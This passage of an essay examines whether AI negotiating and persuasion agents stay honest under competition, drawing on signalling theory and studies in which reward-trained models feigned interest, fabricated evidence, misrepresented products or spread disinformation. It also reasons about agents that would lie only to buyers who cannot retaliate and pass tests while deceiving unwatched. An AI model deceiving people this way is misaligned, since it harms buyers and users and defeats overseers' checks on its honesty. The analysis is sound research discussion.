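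Lachmann and colleagues give the black bib of a male sparrow, which indicates how well he fights, as an example of a signal that is easy to produce. Other sparrows attack males that fight less well than their bibs indicate. A sparrow can check a bib by starting a fight, whereas a peahen cannot check a peacock's genes before she mates. The researchers therefore predict signals that are easy to produce where interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim, and burdensome signals elsewhere.

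In a negotiation, "delivery within three days" is like the sparrow's bib, because the buyer will soon find out whether it is true. "I cannot go below 60" is like the peacock's genes, because the buyer may never learn the seller's limit. A seller's agent may have to make that claim believable at some cost, for example by refusing an offer of 59. A deposit works better for claims that somebody can check later. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of detection, lying is unprofitable only if the liar stands to lose more than 30. The liar already stands to lose 20 in future trade, so a deposit of slightly more than 10 would be enough. The seller would forfeit it if the claim proved false and otherwise get it back.

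Punishment deters lying only if those who punish make few mistakes. Lachmann and colleagues point out that if sparrows misread bibs, honest birds get attacked too. Suppose a platform's monitor catches 20 per cent of lies but also condemns 10 per cent of honest statements. Lying then adds only 10 percentage points to the risk of punishment, an expected loss of 2 in trade, so a lie that gains 3 is worth telling again.

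Punishment also teaches agents to avoid lies that hurt somebody who will find out and can respond, which is narrower than sincerity. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a dealer selling a car that gets 20 miles per gallon. If he says 30, the buyer will be angry when she discovers the truth, and may sue him or ruin his reputation. If he says 10, she will probably do nothing, although the statement is just as false.

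An agent may have no reason to punish dishonesty. A buyer's agent that will never meet the seller again gains nothing for its principal by pursuing a complaint, so it may leave that to others, who may do the same. Repeated dealings ease the problem because a cheated buyer can take its business elsewhere. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* presents a model in which cheap signals evolve despite a conflict of interests, provided that the same individuals keep meeting.

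### Hearers who check

Human hearers try to avoid being deceived, as well as retaliating when they are. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Other people's interests often overlap with ours but rarely match them exactly, so Sperber and colleagues think hearers may need this vigilance to benefit from communication.

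Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much of human honesty hearers' vigilance explains. Michaelian (2013) finds that vigilance is only weakly effective because people are poor at spotting false messages, and concludes that communication is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest. Sperber replies in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that this honesty is largely a result of vigilance. Both could be partly right, because a small chance of detection can deter many lies when a speaker has much to lose. Hearers may therefore catch few liars and still keep most speakers honest.

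The disagreement matters for agent design. If honesty depends on vigilant hearers, developers can protect it by building buyers' agents that ask for evidence. But if it depends more on speakers' dispositions, a market of watchful buyers won't make up for sellers' agents trained to exploit them.

Competition may not make hearers more watchful, even when trusting a liar costs them money. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a buyer and rewarded it only for profit. When neither side knew the other's limit, the trained buyer became slightly more credulous, by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 4, and this recurred in about ten separate training runs. The seller it practised against was not learning to exploit it, so the training put little pressure on the buyer to become suspicious.

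### Agents that learned to feign interest

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a study by Facebook and Georgia Tech, is the classic demonstration that training for points can produce deception. Two players divided a set of books, hats and balls. Each player's values for the whole set added up to 10, and neither could see the other's values. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Some then practised against a fixed copy of the imitator, with their own score as the reward. The strongest version also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible message.

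In one game only the two hats were worth points to this agent, but it began by asking for the four books as well. When the human refused, it gave up the books, kept both hats and scored a perfect 10, while the human got 6. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of this tactic but do not say how often it occurred. They note that the people in the original data were generally honest, which suggests that the agents learned the tactic more by pursuing points than by imitating people.

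In that game, the agent made a proposal and then said, truthfully, that it needed the hats, so it asserted nothing false. This would not break a rule against asserting what one does not believe, but it would violate Habermas's claim to sincerity, because that claim also covers the wishes a speaker expresses.

Against the imitator, the strongest agent scored 8.3 on average and the imitator 4.2. People reached a deal with this agent in 57 per cent of games, compared with 77 per cent with the imitator, even though walking away earned them nothing. The agent had not learned from its fixed training partner that people resent being pushed. Lewis and colleagues kept that partner fixed because, when both sides learned at once, their messages drifted away from human language. Researchers still use the game, and the instructions in *IB-RL* (2026) tell each agent that its reward depends solely on the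 points it receives.

### "Moloch's Bargain"

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition for an audience makes language models less truthful. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both versions.

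The audience preferred texts from the model trained with text feedback to the original model's in 50.5 to 57.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and task. The table gives the percentage of texts in which another model, GPT-4o, found harmful content.

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
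| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In 925 comparisons of sales texts, real people preferred the trained Llama model's text 56.2 per cent of the time.

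The headline figures are more dramatic than these results. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The model with the 6.3-point gain misrepresented products only 5.7 per cent more often than before. The abstract's election figures also combine different models. For the 14 per cent rise, GPT-4o flagged about 27 of 1,024 pitches instead of 23, a difference that could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to dismiss as chance.

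El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of biographies. The trained models again won more often. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The kind of dishonesty that training encourages seems to depend on the audience.

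The audience in these experiments could not check any claim or punish the speaker later. In the condition for lying, *d* and *F* were therefore both zero, and any lie that won a customer benefited the speaker. Dishonesty rose without anyone asking for it, which is worrying. But even with nothing to deter them, the trained models misrepresented fewer than 3 per cent of products to the original audience. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise fabrications. They also observe that when AI assistants do the buying, language models will be the actual customers rather than a stand-in for them.

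### A stronger test, and a weaker one

There seems to be no direct replication of El and Zou's study yet, but *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examined the same mechanism and found a much larger effect. The study used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A model acting as prosecutor had three turns to persuade a model acting as juror, using only a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted.

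The smaller of two prosecutor models faced a stubborn juror, who began with a belief of 0.1. It fabricated about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. It raised the juror's belief by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after. It fabricated less with a neutral juror. So a hearer who is merely hard to convince may encourage fabrication, because she increases the reward for striking claims. A vigilant hearer in Sperber's sense has to check claims and discount the false ones.

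Wei and colleagues found that logical appeals, as well as misrepresentation and pressure, were associated with larger shifts in belief. The reward did not distinguish between them. When the researchers first showed the model some honest examples, gave it guidance on acceptable tactics and penalised dishonest ones during training, they got a much better balance between persuasion and honesty. With such a penalty, the developer detects and punishes dishonesty in advance. But a firm that adopts it may give up some persuasiveness that a competitor keeps.

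Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor models whether the claims they had invented were true, and found that models with more training were worse at recognising them as false. Some of the fabrication was therefore not lying, and selection can make agents' claims less true without making the agents insincere. An agent that believes its own inventions, in the functional sense, will pass any test that compares what it says with what it takes to be true, but buyers who believed it would still lose money.

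Bargaining experiments also show honesty declining. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, training for profit lowered honesty scores by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers, on the same scale from 0 to 4. One trained seller got prices so high that the average buyer lost money. A single model trained to play both sides against itself closed fewer deals, and the two sides together lost up to 14 per cent of the available gains. Each bargain was separate, so a bad reputation couldn't hurt an agent in later deals.

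*Evolving Deception* studies agents that revise their own instructions. In a version of its bidding game that permitted deception, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview raised its share of contracts won from 12 to 56 per cent after one revision, and it also became more deceptive. The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", one that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone uses it. A single revision cannot establish that, because it would take many rounds with clients who learn to distrust extravagant bids. The client in this game could not check the bidders' abilities.

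Not every experiment found a decline. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reward training produced no statistically clear change in how often agents deceived, though the run may have been too short. Training for honesty made them lie less often. The experiments suggest that rewarding success alone tends to erode honesty where nobody checks, though the amount varies enormously with the task. They provide little evidence about markets where buyers remember, because hardly any of them included such a market.

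### Honesty that stops where retaliation stops

Suppose that buyers do remember, and that competition produces sellers' agents that rarely lie. These agents might still not recognise a norm of sincerity. If an agent tells the lie that gains 3 to a regular customer who has a 25 per cent chance of detecting it and whose future trade is worth 20, the seller loses an average of 5 in future trade. The seller loses nothing if the agent lies to someone who is buying once, without an agent of her own and with no way to share her experience. An agent that selection has fitted precisely to these incentives would be honest with the regular customer and lie to the one-time buyer.

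An agent that recognised the norm Habermas and Apel describe would treat "that isn't true" as a reason to withdraw a claim, whoever said it, even someone with no power to harm the agent. Competition selects for this response only when the objector can affect the agent's results.

Acquiring the norm through selection would not by itself stop an agent from recognising it, and neither would acquiring it from human writing. Whether the agent does recognise it depends on how it now responds to an objection it could safely ignore.

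Selection may also favor honesty toward buyers who have no way to compare notes. An agent that cannot tell these buyers from the others does best to be honest with all of them. This protection depends on the agent's ignorance, so it weakens as agents get better at identifying whom they are dealing with.

### Could committed honesty win?

Several philosophers and economists, including David Gauthier in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and Robert Frank in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), have argued that people who are honest by disposition do better than people who calculate each time whether to be honest. People prefer to deal with someone they can trust even when cheating would be safe, so a person who would cheat whenever it benefited him loses opportunities to make deals, provided that others can tell what kind of person he is.

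An invented example shows when this might work for agents. Suppose an honest deal earns a seller 10, and in one deal out of four the seller could safely lie to earn another 3. A calculating agent, which lies whenever it is safe, averages 10.75 per deal. A buyer that recognises a committed honest agent can skip an inspection and pay 1 more, so the honest agent averages more than the calculating one if over three-quarters of buyers recognise it.

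An agent can also misjudge the risk of being caught. If it puts the chance of detection at 10 per cent, it expects to gain 1 from the lie worth 3. If the true chance is 20 per cent, it loses 1 on average. Where such misjudgements are common, an agent that never lies may earn more than one that lies when it seems safe.

Buyers would have difficulty recognizing honest agents. Frank thought that emotions such as guilt show in people's faces and are hard to fake, but an AI agent can produce any tone its developers like. Copies partly make up for this. If a thousand agents run the same model under the same instructions, a buyer can learn about one from the records of the others, which it could never do with human brokers. But the seller can change the instructions overnight, and passing tests doesn't guarantee honesty in a real sale. Buyers would need assurance about which version they are dealing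 with, what its instructions are, and how it behaves when nobody is watching.

Even where buyers can get this assurance, they will pay only for an agent's honesty towards them, so an agent that is reliably honest with such buyers and lies to everyone else could earn more than one that is honest with everyone. Gauthier accepted a similar limit in his theory. His cooperators restrain themselves only with people likely to do the same, and he acknowledged that a morality built on mutual advantage does not protect those who have nothing to offer.
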